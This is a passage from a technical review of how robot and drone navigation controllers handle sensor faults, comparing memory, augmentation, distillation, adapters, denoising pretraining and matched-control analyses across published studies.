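The abstract reports up to 80% of peak performance when only half the observations arrive, but the detailed results support this for only one of three tasks. With the better of its two types of memory on each task, the success rates were:

| Task | Memory, all observations | Memory, half missing | No memory, all observations | No memory, half missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
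| Slide a plate | 95% | 9% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| Press a handle | 82% | 7% | 39.3% | 1.0% |
| Close a drawer | 72.1% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 37.3% |

Memory clearly helped on the drawer task. On the other two tasks, both versions failed almost completely when half the observations were missing. When 80% of the observations arrived, the version with memory slid the plate successfully in 45% of runs and the version without memory in 23.6%. Each kept about half of the performance it had with all observations, so most of the memory version's advantage on that task existed before any observations went missing.

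The collapse is striking because the gaps were short. With p = 0.5, a gap lasts two steps on average, and only about 3% of gaps last longer than five. An arm and a plate move little in two steps, so repeating the last observation might have worked well. Noronha and Liang did not include that comparison. They describe hiding observations during training but list training with different drop rates as future work, so it isn't clear how much the networks were trained on gaps.

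Short gaps can therefore do serious harm if each one feeds the network a misleading input. When NavTrust turned frames black at random, its colour-only navigation systems also succeeded about a quarter less often. The earlier comparison of one long gap with eight short ones assumed that the robot continues sensibly during each gap, but a burst of zeros may prevent this.

### A map that lasts through the gap

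Yang and colleagues' drone uses a more explicit form of memory. Its software, called ALONE, divides the space within 10 metres to each side of the drone into small cells and stores the probabilities of different arrangements of obstacles. When the drone moves, the software shifts these arrangements to match, and a trained network fills in parts the camera has not seen. When a depth image arrives, a second network uses it to correct the estimate. Otherwise, the software skips this correction, so a missing image can't overwrite the map. Training includes many steps without images, so the networks practise predicting during gaps.

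With the software choosing when to take an image, the drone succeeded in 98% of flights among the regular obstacles and 97% among the hidden passages. Half of its successful flights needed no more than 7 images in the regular scene and 16 in the scene with hidden passages. With a conventional map, which records only what the camera has measured, the drone did as well at ten images a second. At one image a second, it succeeded in 64% of flights in the regular scene and 28% in the scene with hidden passages.

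Yang and colleagues also replaced ALONE's estimate with a recurrent state-space model, the kind of general-purpose memory used in DreamerV3. The success rates fell to 59% and 75%, even though this model had the same training data and the same rules for moving and taking images. It often assigned high confidence to parts of the map that were wrong. A memory that carries an estimate through a gap can therefore be dangerous unless it also tracks how uncertain that estimate is.

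ALONE's predictions depend on familiar surroundings. The benefit of filling in unseen space shrank by about three quarters when Yang and colleagues placed the same obstacles at random instead of in a regular pattern. The drone also had a reliable estimate of its own motion throughout. On the real drone, this came from a separate camera and motion sensor that stayed on while the depth camera was not in use. All ten real flights succeeded, but each covered only 10 metres, among regularly arranged obstacles. In the main tests, the drone took an image whenever it needed one, which a robot with a broken camera cannot do.

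### Whether freezing is safe

Wisniewski and colleagues call the clean-trained PPO controller's behaviour a "safe" strategy of waiting when it is uncertain of its readings. The description has some merit, because under noise this controller crashed in 24 runs and the noise-trained one in 51. Near people or fragile objects, a stationary robot is usually preferable to one that keeps driving without usable sensors.

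But the controller had no measure of uncertainty and no instruction to wait. It turned unfamiliar scans into commands that happened to move the robot very little. The noise may have made the network command low speeds, as if obstacles were close on all sides, or it may have produced left and right turns that cancelled out. The plotted paths alone don't show which happened.

Another network could instead keep the robot moving during a fault. In Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's flicker test, the comparison robots kept moving and hit obstacles dozens of times per run. Some controllers cannot stop the robot even when stopping would be right. Salvi and Krovi (2025), in *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation*, limit their wheeled robot's speed commands to between 0.1 and 1 metre per second, so its network cannot command it to stand still.

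Freezing also made the fault permanent in the Cranfield maze, because the sensor recovered only after the robot left the zone. In a real building, a robot that stops in a doorway can block an exit until somebody moves it.

A designed stop has a definite trigger and a way to resume. ALONE estimates the probability that each cell of its map is correct, and the drone makes a movement only if that probability is at least 97% for every cell along the path. If no movement qualifies, the drone stops. It then requests a new image if the camera is likely to see enough of the uncertain area. This caution slows the drone when images are infrequent. Successful flights among the hidden passages took a median of 284 seconds when an image arrived every 16 seconds, compared with 110 seconds when one arrived every 2 seconds.

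Rehberg and Alexis used the reward to train their drone to be cautious. One term of the reward was the commanded speed multiplied by the share of map cells around the direction of travel that contained a real measurement. This term was highest when the drone flew quickly into well-covered space and zero when it flew into a completely blind area. The drone turned on the spot before flying forward when its only camera faced away from the goal.

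This did not prevent every crash. Drones that lost one camera partway through a run crashed in 15% of runs if they had started with two cameras, 10% with three and 5% with four. Still, the designers chose the behaviour and could measure how often it failed.

For faults tied to a place, Wisniewski and colleagues suggest adding a higher-level controller that can change the robot's immediate goal from reaching the target to leaving the noisy zone. A simpler rule would be to reverse along the last metre of the path, where the sensor was working a moment earlier. The robot could then look for a way around the zone, provided the target isn't inside it.

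## Unfamiliar input and missing information as separate causes

The clean-trained robot may have stalled in the noisy part of the Cranfield maze because the noise hid the obstacles so thoroughly that no controller could have steered around them. Or the scans may still have contained enough information to steer by, but the network could not use it because it had never trained on similar scans. The success rate falls in both cases, so it does not show which cause is responsible. Training with noise helps only if the information is still in the scans. If it is gone, the robot needs a better sensor or a spare one.

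Researchers can separate the effects of unfamiliar input from those of missing information with a matched control, a controller trained with the fault present. Its score measures how well the task can be done despite the fault.

### Dividing the drop

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) applied this method to image recognition in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and the original classifier had failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike its training data.

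Let C be the clean score, U the score of the same controller under a fault it was not trained for, and M the score of the matched control under that fault. Then

C − U = (C − M) + (M − U)

C − M estimates how much performance drops because information is missing, and M − U estimates how much it drops because the input is unfamiliar. For the photographs, these drops are about 13 and 63 points.

The equation holds for any value of M, so the accuracy of the split depends on the control. Ideally, M would be the best score any controller could reach with the faulty sensor. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) links this limit to mutual information, a measure of how much information the altered input still carries about the right answer. The limit cannot be higher than the best possible score with a working sensor, because a controller given a clean image could blur it and then act exactly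 like the best controller for blurred images. If C − M is negative, either the clean-trained controller was not as good as it could have been or the difference is due to chance.

Real training usually falls short of the limit, which makes the performance loss from missing information look too large and the loss from unfamiliar input look too small.

### Fine-tuned controllers in ROBUSTNAV

Chattopadhyay and colleagues provided matched controls for four of their camera faults. They fine-tuned the point-goal controller that uses only a colour camera and a position sensor, continuing its training with the fault present. The table gives success rates in per cent and the two drops in success in percentage points. Without any faults, the success rate was 98.8%.

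| Fault | Fine-tuned | Not fine-tuned | Missing information | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 97.2 | 75.9 | 1.6 | 21.3 |
| Cracked lens | 96.5 | 82.1 | 2.3 | 14.5 |
| Spatter | 91.8 | 33.6 | 7.0 | 58.2 |
| Narrow view | 72.9 | 42.5 | 25.9 | 30.4 |

Spatter reduced performance the most, but fine-tuning recovered almost 90% of the loss. Fine-tuning recovered only a little over half of the loss caused by the narrow view. On this evidence, a robot with a dirty lens mainly needs different training, while a robot with a narrow view might also need a wider lens.

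Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the fine-tuned scores an "anecdotal upper bound", and these scores could be either too high or too low. They could be too high because the robot was fine-tuned in the target environment, so it may have learned the rooms as well as the fault. A robot that already knows where the walls are can rely less on its camera. The cracked-lens score could also be too high because each test apartment had its own fixed crack, so the robot may have practised with the same cracks it later faced in the test.

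The fine-tuned controller's success with the narrow view probably did not depend on knowing the test apartments. Another version, trained on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images but never in the test apartments, succeeded in 71.7% of narrow-view runs, almost as many as the fine-tuned one. Its SPL was lower, at 54.5% against 61.8%, so the fine-tuned robot took shorter routes, possibly because it knew the apartments. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune the controller with each fault in the 60 training apartments and test it in the other 15.

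The fine-tuned scores could be too low because the extra training lasted only about 166,000 steps, or 0.2% of the original 75 million. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose this length because it was enough for a reasonable recovery under the most severe faults, but learning may not have levelled off by then. More training might recover some of the 26 points now attributed to missing information in the narrow view.

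They did not fine-tune any object-goal controllers. Missing information probably matters more for those controllers, since a robot that cannot make out a mug in a blurred image has no goal coordinates to use instead.

### Losing a laser and never having one

Results from Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's fly-brain robot allow the same calculation for a lost sensor. With both cameras working, FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded in 96.6% of runs with its laser on and 83.8% with it off. A sister network that never had a laser succeeded in 95.2%. The missing distances therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 12.8-point drop, and that 1.4-point difference was not statistically significant. The other 11.4 points come from taking the laser away from a network trained to use it.

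Collisions show the same pattern. FLYNN-LiDAR had 19.3 per run without its laser, while the sister network had 2.0. Losing the sensor was worse for the robot than never having had it, possibly because the dead laser sent zeros, which mean open floor.

The split becomes erratic in the other conditions. The table again gives success rates in per cent and costs in percentage points.

| Condition | Laser on | Laser off | Never had a laser | Missing information | Unfamiliar input |
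|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras on | 96.6 | 83.8 | 95.2 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Left camera off | 73.4 | 55.0 | 83.4 | −10.0 | 28.4 |
| Right camera off | 91.6 | 74.4 | 81.0 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Both cameras off | 64.6 | 45.2 | 53.4 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Unfamiliar textures | 58.4 | 44.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −15.0 |

The 10-point difference in the second row is more likely to have arisen because FLYNN-LiDAR happened to depend heavily on its left camera, unlike the sister network, than because having less information helped the robot. Neither network trained with a camera missing or with unfamiliar textures, so the sister network is a matched control only for the laser, and only the first row is a fair use of the method.

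Even that row compares networks that were each trained only once. Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each condition because repeated training gives slightly different results. The sister network also had more training, with 618 updates and 698 new practice runs, compared with 400 and 300 for FLYNN-LiDAR. Some of its 11.4-point lead could come from the extra training. The gap in collisions is harder to explain that way, because FLYNN-LiDAR avoided obstacles about as well as the sister network when its laser worked.

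A robot could carry a second controller trained without the laser and switch to it when the laser fails. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), Liu, Siravuru and colleagues tested a related arrangement in a car-racing simulator. They trained separate controllers for position and motion readings, laser scans and camera images, and another network to choose among them. The arrangement's score fell by 51.7% when they added mild sensor noise. They attribute this to overfitting in the single-sensor controllers, which had trained with perfect readings. A controller that copes well without one sensor can still fail when the others become noisy.

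### Robots trained without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained a point-goal controller with no camera, laser or touch sensor. It received only the goal's coordinates and its own exact position and heading. It reached the goal in 95.1% of 1,008 runs across 18 buildings absent from training. A depth-camera controller from an earlier study, trained on a larger set of buildings, scored 94.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

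The blind robot spent most of its time following walls. If it tried to move forward and its position changed less than usual, it had hit something. Wijmans and colleagues could tell with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state whether the last move had caused a collision. When they limited the network to its latest reading, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

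A robot can ignore its camera, so a dirty or narrow image cannot lower the best attainable score below a blind robot's. Yet ROBUSTNAV's robot, which also had a memory and a position sensor, failed in more than half of its runs with spatter or the narrow view. If a blind robot could reach 95.1% in the same apartments, missing information would explain at most about 4 points of either drop. Too little training would then explain most of the 26 points that fine-tuning did not recover for the narrow view.

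However, the two studies are not directly comparable. The blind controller trained for about 2 billion steps, compared with 75 million in ROBUSTNAV, and could take up to 2,000 steps per run instead of 300. It also turned 10 degrees at a time instead of 30, and its movements were exact. The difference in step limits may not matter much. The blind robot covered about 89 metres in 1,000 steps, and its successful paths were roughly one and a half times as long as necessary. At that rate, ROBUSTNAV's longest route of 9.6 metres would take about 160 steps, which is within its limit of 300. The much longer training could matter a great deal.

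Sighted robots may fail when their cameras do because they never needed to learn the blind robot's method. Wijmans and colleagues reconstructed rough floor maps from the blind network's memory, but found no conclusive evidence of such maps in the memory of depth-camera networks. They suspect that training produces simpler solutions when a camera makes them possible. If so, a sighted robot whose camera fails has not learned to build a map from the position it still receives at every step.

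The same study shows how far knowledge of a building can replace a camera, which is relevant to the objection to ROBUSTNAV's fine-tuning. A blind controller trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths and reached every goal there, but it reached none in new buildings. ROBUSTNAV gives the goal's position relative to the robot, so the fine-tuned robot could use a memorised floor plan only if it recognised the apartment through the dirty lens.

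How much information a fault removes also depends on how performance is measured. In this comparison, the depth camera did not improve the success rate, but it raised SPL by 20 points, from 62.9% for the blind robot to 83.0%. The blind robot finds walls by running into them. If every run had ended at the first collision, it would probably have failed most of them, and the loss of sight would count mainly as missing information. The result also depends on an exact position sensor, which few real robots have indoors.

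### Where the split breaks down

A matched control can learn to use the fault as a clue. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem in image classification, where a retrained network may infer the answer from the pattern of removed pixels. A blackout could help a robot similarly. In the Cranfield test without obstacles, the blackout zone always surrounded the goal, so with a 3-metre zone a black picture meant the goal was at most 2.1 metres away. A controller trained on that map could learn to search nearby whenever the picture went black, and its score would understate how much the blackout had hidden. Wisniewski and colleagues largely avoided this by placing the zones at random during training.

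A control can also perform worse than the controller it is meant to check. In the 7-metre laser-noise zones, TD3 did worse after training with noise than after training without it, which would make the estimated loss in performance from unfamiliar input negative. In that case, the higher of the two scores is the better estimate of how well a controller can do with the noisy sensor data.

The split is unreliable for PPO in the same zones because the noise-trained controller had learned to gamble on driving through the noise. Its extra successes don't show that it read the noisy scans any better. For lost success, the split gives plausible figures of 29.0 points for missing information and 18.8 for unfamiliar input. For crashes in the plotted runs, the same method would mean that missing information caused 30 more per 100 runs and unfamiliar input prevented 27.

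Some faults leave the sensor readings intact but require the robot to move differently. In ROBUSTNAV, disabling a turn command cut point-goal success to 20.6%, with or without a depth camera. Any gain from fine-tuning here would reflect a new way of moving more than a better reading of unfamiliar images.

A sensor fault can have the same effect, because what a robot senses depends on where it turns. When Rehberg and Alexis switched their drone from a camera facing the goal to one facing the other way, the drone lacked a view ahead only until it turned round. It also flew successfully after they replaced one depth camera with a sensor whose field of view was 56 by 44 degrees instead of 87 by 58.

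ROBUSTNAV's narrow-view robot could likewise see the sides of a room by turning more often, though this would take extra steps. Its improvement after fine-tuning may come from using each image better or from looking around more. Researchers could tell which by measuring how much of each room came into view during the runs. If the fine-tuned robot saw no more of the room than the original, it must have made better use of the same information.

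## Whether training on corrupted inputs removes the failure

If the readings from a faulty sensor still contain enough information to choose the correct action, a network can in principle learn to do so by training with the fault present. The simplest method is image augmentation, in which a program alters some of the training images, for example by blurring them, but leaves the correct action unchanged. The network then has to learn to choose that action from the altered images too.

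Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, show that training on corrupted inputs can work well. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps with a depth camera, and tested it with four severe depth faults. After training on clean images only, the robot completed between 4% and 38% of its runs, depending on the fault. Training on the same fault used in the test raised this to between 69% and 87%.

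The case for training on corrupted inputs is strong. Engineers know many of the ways sensors fail, and a program can easily add those faults to millions of images. The robot needs no extra hardware or separate fault detector. But the case holds only if simulated faults are close enough to real ones, tolerance of the faults used in training carries over to others, the robot still performs well enough with clean sensors, and it learns to act safely under a fault.

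### Ways to train on faults

Jiang and colleagues compared several training methods on ETPNav, the instruction-following system that plans its waypoints from depth. Per-frame augmentation applies a newly chosen fault to each image, while per-episode augmentation applies the same fault for the whole run, like dirt on a lens.

Distillation uses two networks. A teacher first trains on corrupted data. A student then trains on corrupted readings to choose the right action, match the probability the teacher gives to each action, and produce internal features similar to the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities and features give the student more detailed guidance than the right action alone.

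Adapters are small layers that engineers insert into a trained network whose own weights stay fixed. An adapter turns the features x into

x + U·f(D·x)

where D compresses the features into fewer numbers, f is a simple nonlinear function and U expands the result again. U starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first and learns only the correction that faulty input requires. Training adjusted only about 4% of ETPNav's parameters.

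The table gives ETPNav's retention scores, then its success rates in per cent with each depth fault. Its retention score for depth was 0.62 before any remedy.

| | Per frame | Per episode | Distillation | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, colour faults | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Retention, depth faults | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian jitter | 33 | 59 | 42 | 55 |
| Missing pixels | 51 | 25 | 66 | 54 |
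| Multipath echoes | 31 | 43 | 61 | 62 |
| Quantization | 59 | 61 | 52 | 60 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage of per-episode training to ETPNav's map. A constant fault lets the system update its graph of waypoints consistently, while a fault that changes with every image makes the waypoints unstable. The results for individual faults only partly fit this explanation. Per-episode training did much better with jitter but halved the success rate with missing pixels. It also did slightly worse when frames turned black at random (52% against 58%), perhaps because that fault comes and goes within a run. Training with stronger faults raised the per-episode retention scores only slightly, to 0.94 for colour and 0.75 for depth.

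Adapters gave the best result for depth but by far the worst for colour, with success rates between 14% and 30%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor colour result to a mismatch between the adapters and ETPNav's colour network, an ordinary ResNet-50. The adapters alone may not explain the depth result, because the same remedy also gave less weight to any camera view whose features differed greatly from the panorama's average.

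For sensors that fail completely, Liu and colleagues introduced sensor-dropout training in 2017. Their simulated racing car had three inputs: ten numbers describing its motion and position, a laser scan and a camera image. Three sensors allow 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations with at least one switched on, and training picked among these at random. The program set the features of the missing sensors to zero and multiplied the rest by

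α = (number of features from all sensors) / (number from the sensors still on)

so that later layers received a total input of roughly the usual size. The camera supplied 87.9% of the features, so without it the program multiplied the others by about eight. An additional loss penalised the network when different combinations of sensors led to different steering or acceleration.

Mild sensor noise lowered the car's score by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for the separate single-sensor controllers described earlier. That comparison does not isolate the effect of sensor dropout, because the car also used a single joint network. The sensor-failure tests are more informative, because a joint network without sensor dropout performed poorly in them. Ordinary dropout, which switches off single units instead of whole sensors, helped less than sensor dropout.

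However, the software in those tests already had information about which sensors had failed, so it could rescale the others correctly. The task was also easy to do without the camera or laser, because the ten numbers included the car's position and heading relative to the centre of the track, and there were no obstacles or other cars. This helps explain why the car could still drive with both turned off.

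### Whether simulated faults are close enough to real ones

A program can reproduce a black frame or a rounded distance exactly, but dirt, glare, errors in a position estimate and the ordinary appearance of a room are harder to reproduce.

Rosano, Furnari and colleagues (2020), in *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat*, compared training on simulated pictures with training on real photographs in an office of 150 square metres. They made a 3D scan of the office for the Habitat simulator and collected 24,896 photographs with a robot. As the simulated robot moved through the scan, the program could replace each simulated picture with the closest photograph taken in nearly the same direction. Controllers trained on simulated pictures to reach a given point succeeded in 99.1% of runs with simulated pictures but only 2.2% with photographs. Training on pictures that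 another network, CycleGAN, had converted to look like photographs raised the success rate with photographs to 33.1%. Training on simulated pictures first and then on real photographs, without CycleGAN, raised it to 97.0%.

Rosano and colleagues also tested training with noise, adding random errors to the robot's position sensor and its movements but not to the images. The table gives success rates in per cent under both kinds of noise together.

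| Images | Noise | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Small | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| Simulated | Medium | 51.0 | 52.9 |
| Simulated | Large | 16.2 | 27.9 |
| Photographs | Small | 78.8 | 62.7 |
| Photographs | Medium | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| Photographs | Large | 18.7 | 11.8 |

Training with noise helped with simulated images and mostly did harm with photographs. The one apparent exception, at medium noise, probably comes from a misprint. The paper gives 0.4041 as both the success rate and the SPL of the controller trained without noise. The two can be equal only if every successful run followed the shortest path, which is implausible with a noisy position sensor. At small and large noise, controllers trained without noise have an SPL of about 80% of their success rate, which suggests that the true success rate at medium noise is around 50%. SPL fell after noise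 training at all three levels, from 65.5% to 47.1% at small noise, from 40.4% to 31.2% at medium noise and from 14.7% to 8.3% at large noise.

The paper's text describes the SPL of 65.5% as the result of training with small noise, but the table lists it for a controller trained without noise and tested with noise. The conclusion that training with noise made results worse agrees with the table.

Rosano and colleagues suspect that navigating by real images is harder. The order of training may also matter. With simulated images, the controllers had already learned the images before the noise was added, but with photographs they had to learn the new images and the noise together in 1.2 million steps. Longer training might therefore have reversed the result. It could not have removed all of the loss, because even the small noise had a standard deviation of 20 centimetres in position, as large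 as the permitted distance from the goal.

Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* that a controller trained in simulation beat the same design trained on real-world data by 31 percentage points on a real wheeled robot. They attribute this to an image network pretrained on diverse images and to the simulator, which lets the controller learn from its own actions. The result is good evidence that simulated rooms can be realistic enough for training, but it does not show whether simulated dirt or noise is realistic enough.

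Jiang and colleagues ran a small test with faults on a real robot. ETPNav reached its goal in 25 steps with a clean camera, 50 with noisy low light and 52 with black-out. After training with augmentation, the last two counts fell to 42 and 46, but one step count per condition is weak evidence.

Another reply is that a simulated fault need not be accurate if training covers a wide enough range. Domain randomization applies this idea to the whole simulator. It varies properties such as lighting, surface texture, friction and camera position between runs, in the hope that real conditions fall within the range. Rehberg and Alexis randomized the number, position and angle of their drone's cameras, and the drone later flew with camera layouts it had not trained on. The method covers only what the designers vary. Kirdwichai and colleagues used domain randomization for all their controllers, but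 the one that succeeded 4% of the time had not trained on missing patches of depth data.

### Whether tolerance carries over to other faults

No list of faults to train on can be complete. In one real-world test by Kirdwichai and colleagues, two existing controllers cleared a hurdle in nine of ten trials. When cardboard pillars stood on either side of the hurdle, the controllers failed in all ten, often by steering off course into the pillars. An engineer listing sensor faults would be unlikely to include this case, because the camera worked perfectly and the hurdle was in full view.

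ROBUSTNAV therefore recommended keeping its test faults out of training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues followed this rule when they augmented their training images with random crops, shifts and colour changes. Success with a narrow view rose from 42.5% to 71.7%, probably because a crop enlarged to full size looks much like the picture from a narrower lens. Success rose by about 5 percentage points with defocus blur and 6 with a cracked lens, but fell from 33.6% to 23.9% with spatter, so varying the training images can also do harm.

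Kirdwichai and colleagues tested transfer between faults more systematically. "Flying pixels" gives a tenth of the pixels random distances. Gaussian noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres to every pixel. "Missing patches" removes a fifth of the pixels in drifting patches, and "vine" places a strip close to the camera in a fifth of the frames. The table gives success rates in per cent for the ConvNet, a standard image network, and for REDACT, the team's alternative.

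| Network and training | No fault | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Missing patches | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, clean only | 85.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| ConvNet, flying pixels | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| ConvNet, Gaussian noise | 88.0 | 66.3 | 86.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| ConvNet, missing patches | 77.9 | 35.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 41.3 |
| ConvNet, vine | 88.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
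| REDACT, clean only | 96.0 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| REDACT, missing patches | 95.8 | 75.3 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 62.4 |
| REDACT, vine | 96.2 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 48.4 | 96.2 |

After training on clean inputs, the ConvNet's success rate averaged 22% across the four faults. Training on one fault raised the average to 81% with that fault and 37% with the others, so only about a quarter of the benefit carried over. Much of that transfer was between the two kinds of pixel noise, which both disturb distances across the whole image and so probably call for similar filtering. Transfer also depended on direction. Training on missing patches nearly doubled success with Gaussian noise, but after training on Gaussian noise the robot still failed in more than 80% of runs with missing patches.

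Training on the vine reduced success with flying pixels from 9.3% to 1.9%. The study used different random seeds for testing but not for training, so a difference of that size might disappear if the network were trained again. The failure to transfer is much too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

Sensor dropout has the same limitation. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained their EfficientNet robot with sensors switched off at random, but it still never reached its goal among unfamiliar textures.

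### Denoising and more robust image networks

*Regularized Denoising Masked Visual Pretraining for Robust Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for broad transfer. Its system, RDMAE-Nav, learns to clean up images before it learns to navigate. A robot first collected 60,000 pictures by moving at random through ROBUSTNAV's training apartments. The program added heavy Gaussian noise to a copy of each picture, divided both versions into small squares and hid 75% of the squares. An encoder turned the visible squares into features, and a decoder was trained to reconstruct the whole clean picture from the noisy version's features.

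Training minimised

L = reconstruction error + 0.1 · ½[D(h‖h′) + D(h′‖h)]

where h and h′ are the features of the clean and noisy pictures, which the program treats as probability distributions. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The second term therefore pushes the encoder to produce the same features with and without noise. Afterwards, Peng and colleagues discarded the decoder, froze the encoder and trained the navigation layers on clean images for the usual 75 million steps.

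The table compares success rates, in per cent, with those of ROBUSTNAV's controllers.

| Training | No fault | Spatter | Speckle | Cracked lens | Narrow view | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBUSTNAV, no remedy | 98.8 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 82.1 | 42.5 | 75.9 |
| ROBUSTNAV, augmentation | 98.5 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 88.4 | 71.7 | 81.3 |
| Reconstruction without noise | 92.4 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 49.0 | 31.6 | 67.4 |
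| Reconstruction from noisy images | 94.1 | 89.3 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 54.4 | 92.8 |

RDMAE-Nav succeeded in 89.3% of runs with spatter without training on it, close to the 91.8% for the controller fine-tuned on spatter. The controllers in the two lower rows of the table use the same kind of encoder, so the difference between their results shows the effect of denoising. Hiding parts of the image did not help with spatter on its own, since the version that used only this method succeeded in 8.6% of runs.

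Peng and colleagues leave the differences between faults for further research, but suggest that results improved most for spatter and speckle because these faults resemble Gaussian noise. This is plausible for speckle, but spatter droplets form patches rather than grain. The results for the narrow view support the general idea that denoising helps most with noise-like faults, because the narrow view contains no noise and denoising helped with it less than simple cropping did.

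REDACT, Kirdwichai and colleagues' system, relies more on the design of the image network. After training only on clean images, it averaged 74% with the four faults, twice what the ConvNet scored with faults it had not been trained on. It divides the features of each depth image into 24 cells, and each cell predicts a summary of the whole image. The program ignores a cell if its prediction is farther from the median of the others than it is in 99% of clean readings from that cell. If more than 18 cells are flagged this way, the program ignores only the worst six, so at least a quarter of the cells always remain.

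Ignoring suspicious cells raised success with the vine from 39.0% to 65.7% but made little difference with pixel noise, where the image network mattered more. When Kirdwichai and colleagues replaced that network with the ConvNet and kept the rest of REDACT, success with flying pixels fell from 91.2% to 32.2%.

Training on faults is still useful despite these results. It raised REDACT's success with missing patches from 47.6% to 95.0%, although success with flying pixels fell to 75.3%. A better image network gives some protection against unanticipated faults, but training adds much more protection against the faults that were anticipated.

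### Adapting after deployment

A robot could adjust its network once a fault appears, instead of anticipating it. It has no teacher or reward in a customer's building, so it needs a training task whose answers it can work out itself. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried two such tasks. In rotation prediction, the program turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network must identify the angle. In action prediction, the network receives two successive images and must identify the movement between them. They trained the network on one of these tasks alongside navigation, then on that task alone for about 166,000 steps in the test apartments.

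Adapting by rotation prediction raised success with spatter from 23.5% to 61.1%, well above the ordinary controller's 33.6%. With defocus blur, it raised success from 32.2% to 79.2%, but the ordinary controller already scored 75.9%, so most of the gain made up for the drop in success caused by adding the rotation task. With a cracked lens, adaptation lowered success from 67.1% to 60.4%.

Action prediction made every condition worse. It cut success with clean images from 98.5% to 37.3%, although there was no fault to adapt to. Adaptation changes the image-processing layers to suit the new task, but that task does not measure whether the navigation layers can still use their output. A point-goal robot could check this, since its position sensor shows whether it has reached the goal. If it began to miss more goals, the software could restore the old weights.

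### The cost with clean sensors

Training on faults lowers clean performance in some cases but not others. ROBUSTNAV's augmentation lowered success by 0.4 points and SPL by 2 points. The ConvNet did slightly better on clean depth after training on three of the four faults, but training on missing patches reduced its success from 85.9% to 77.9%. The same training barely reduced REDACT's clean performance, so the effect depends on the network as well as the fault.

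RDMAE-Nav has a 94.1% success rate on clean inputs, compared with 98.8% for ROBUSTNAV's ordinary controller, and its SPL is about 8 points lower. The version without noise scored 92.4% with almost the same SPL, so the loss comes from the different image network or from freezing it, not from denoising.

Jiang and colleagues state that adapters preserve clean performance, but they give no clean scores for the remedied versions of ETPNav, so the remedies' effect on its clean performance is unknown. They apparently used the original ETPNav's clean success rate of about 65% as the baseline for every retention score, because dividing each remedy's average success by its retention score gives that figure every time.

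Whether a known cost is acceptable depends on how often the fault occurs. If training raises success under the fault by g points and lowers clean success by c, it pays off when the fault affects more than a share

c/(g + c)

of all runs. For the ConvNet and missing patches, g is 64.8 and c is 8.0, so the training is worthwhile if the fault affects more than 11% of runs. For the PPO laser controller in the Cranfield maze, training with noise gained 18.8 points in the 7-metre zones and lost 15.0 in the clean maze, which gives a threshold of 44%. Few robots have a noisy scanner that often.

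Too many artificial faults in training can also teach a network to misjudge how likely an obstacle is. Suppose a dark patch in the image is nearly always a chair leg when the robot is deployed, but the training images contain so many artificial droplets that only one patch in five is a chair leg. The penalty is 1 for steering around a patch and 4 for hitting a chair leg. In training, driving straight on has an average penalty of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the network learns to drive straight on and then hits chair legs after deployment. A network with memory could avoid this mistake by learning that droplets stay in the same part of the image while the robot moves.

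### Whether the learned response is safe

Most tests of these remedies measure success and path length, which do not show how the robot behaves when it fails. Peng and colleagues also measured how far from the goal the robot stopped. With spatter, their controller stopped an average of 0.55 metres away, compared with 3.3 metres for the ordinary controller. That is a real improvement, but stopping distance does not show whether the robot hit anything on the way.

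Studies that count crashes report mixed results. The noise-trained controller in the Cranfield maze reached more goals under noise but crashed twice as often, because its reward made taking risks worthwhile. Rehberg and Alexis's drone, which was rewarded for flying where its cameras could see, crashed in only 8% of runs in rooms with 37 obstacles.

The Cranfield result may reflect a badly chosen reward rather than a flaw in training on faults. A designer could, for example, reward slower driving when sensor readings are poor. But this has to be part of the training from the start, because adding faults alone only trains the robot to keep pursuing the existing reward.

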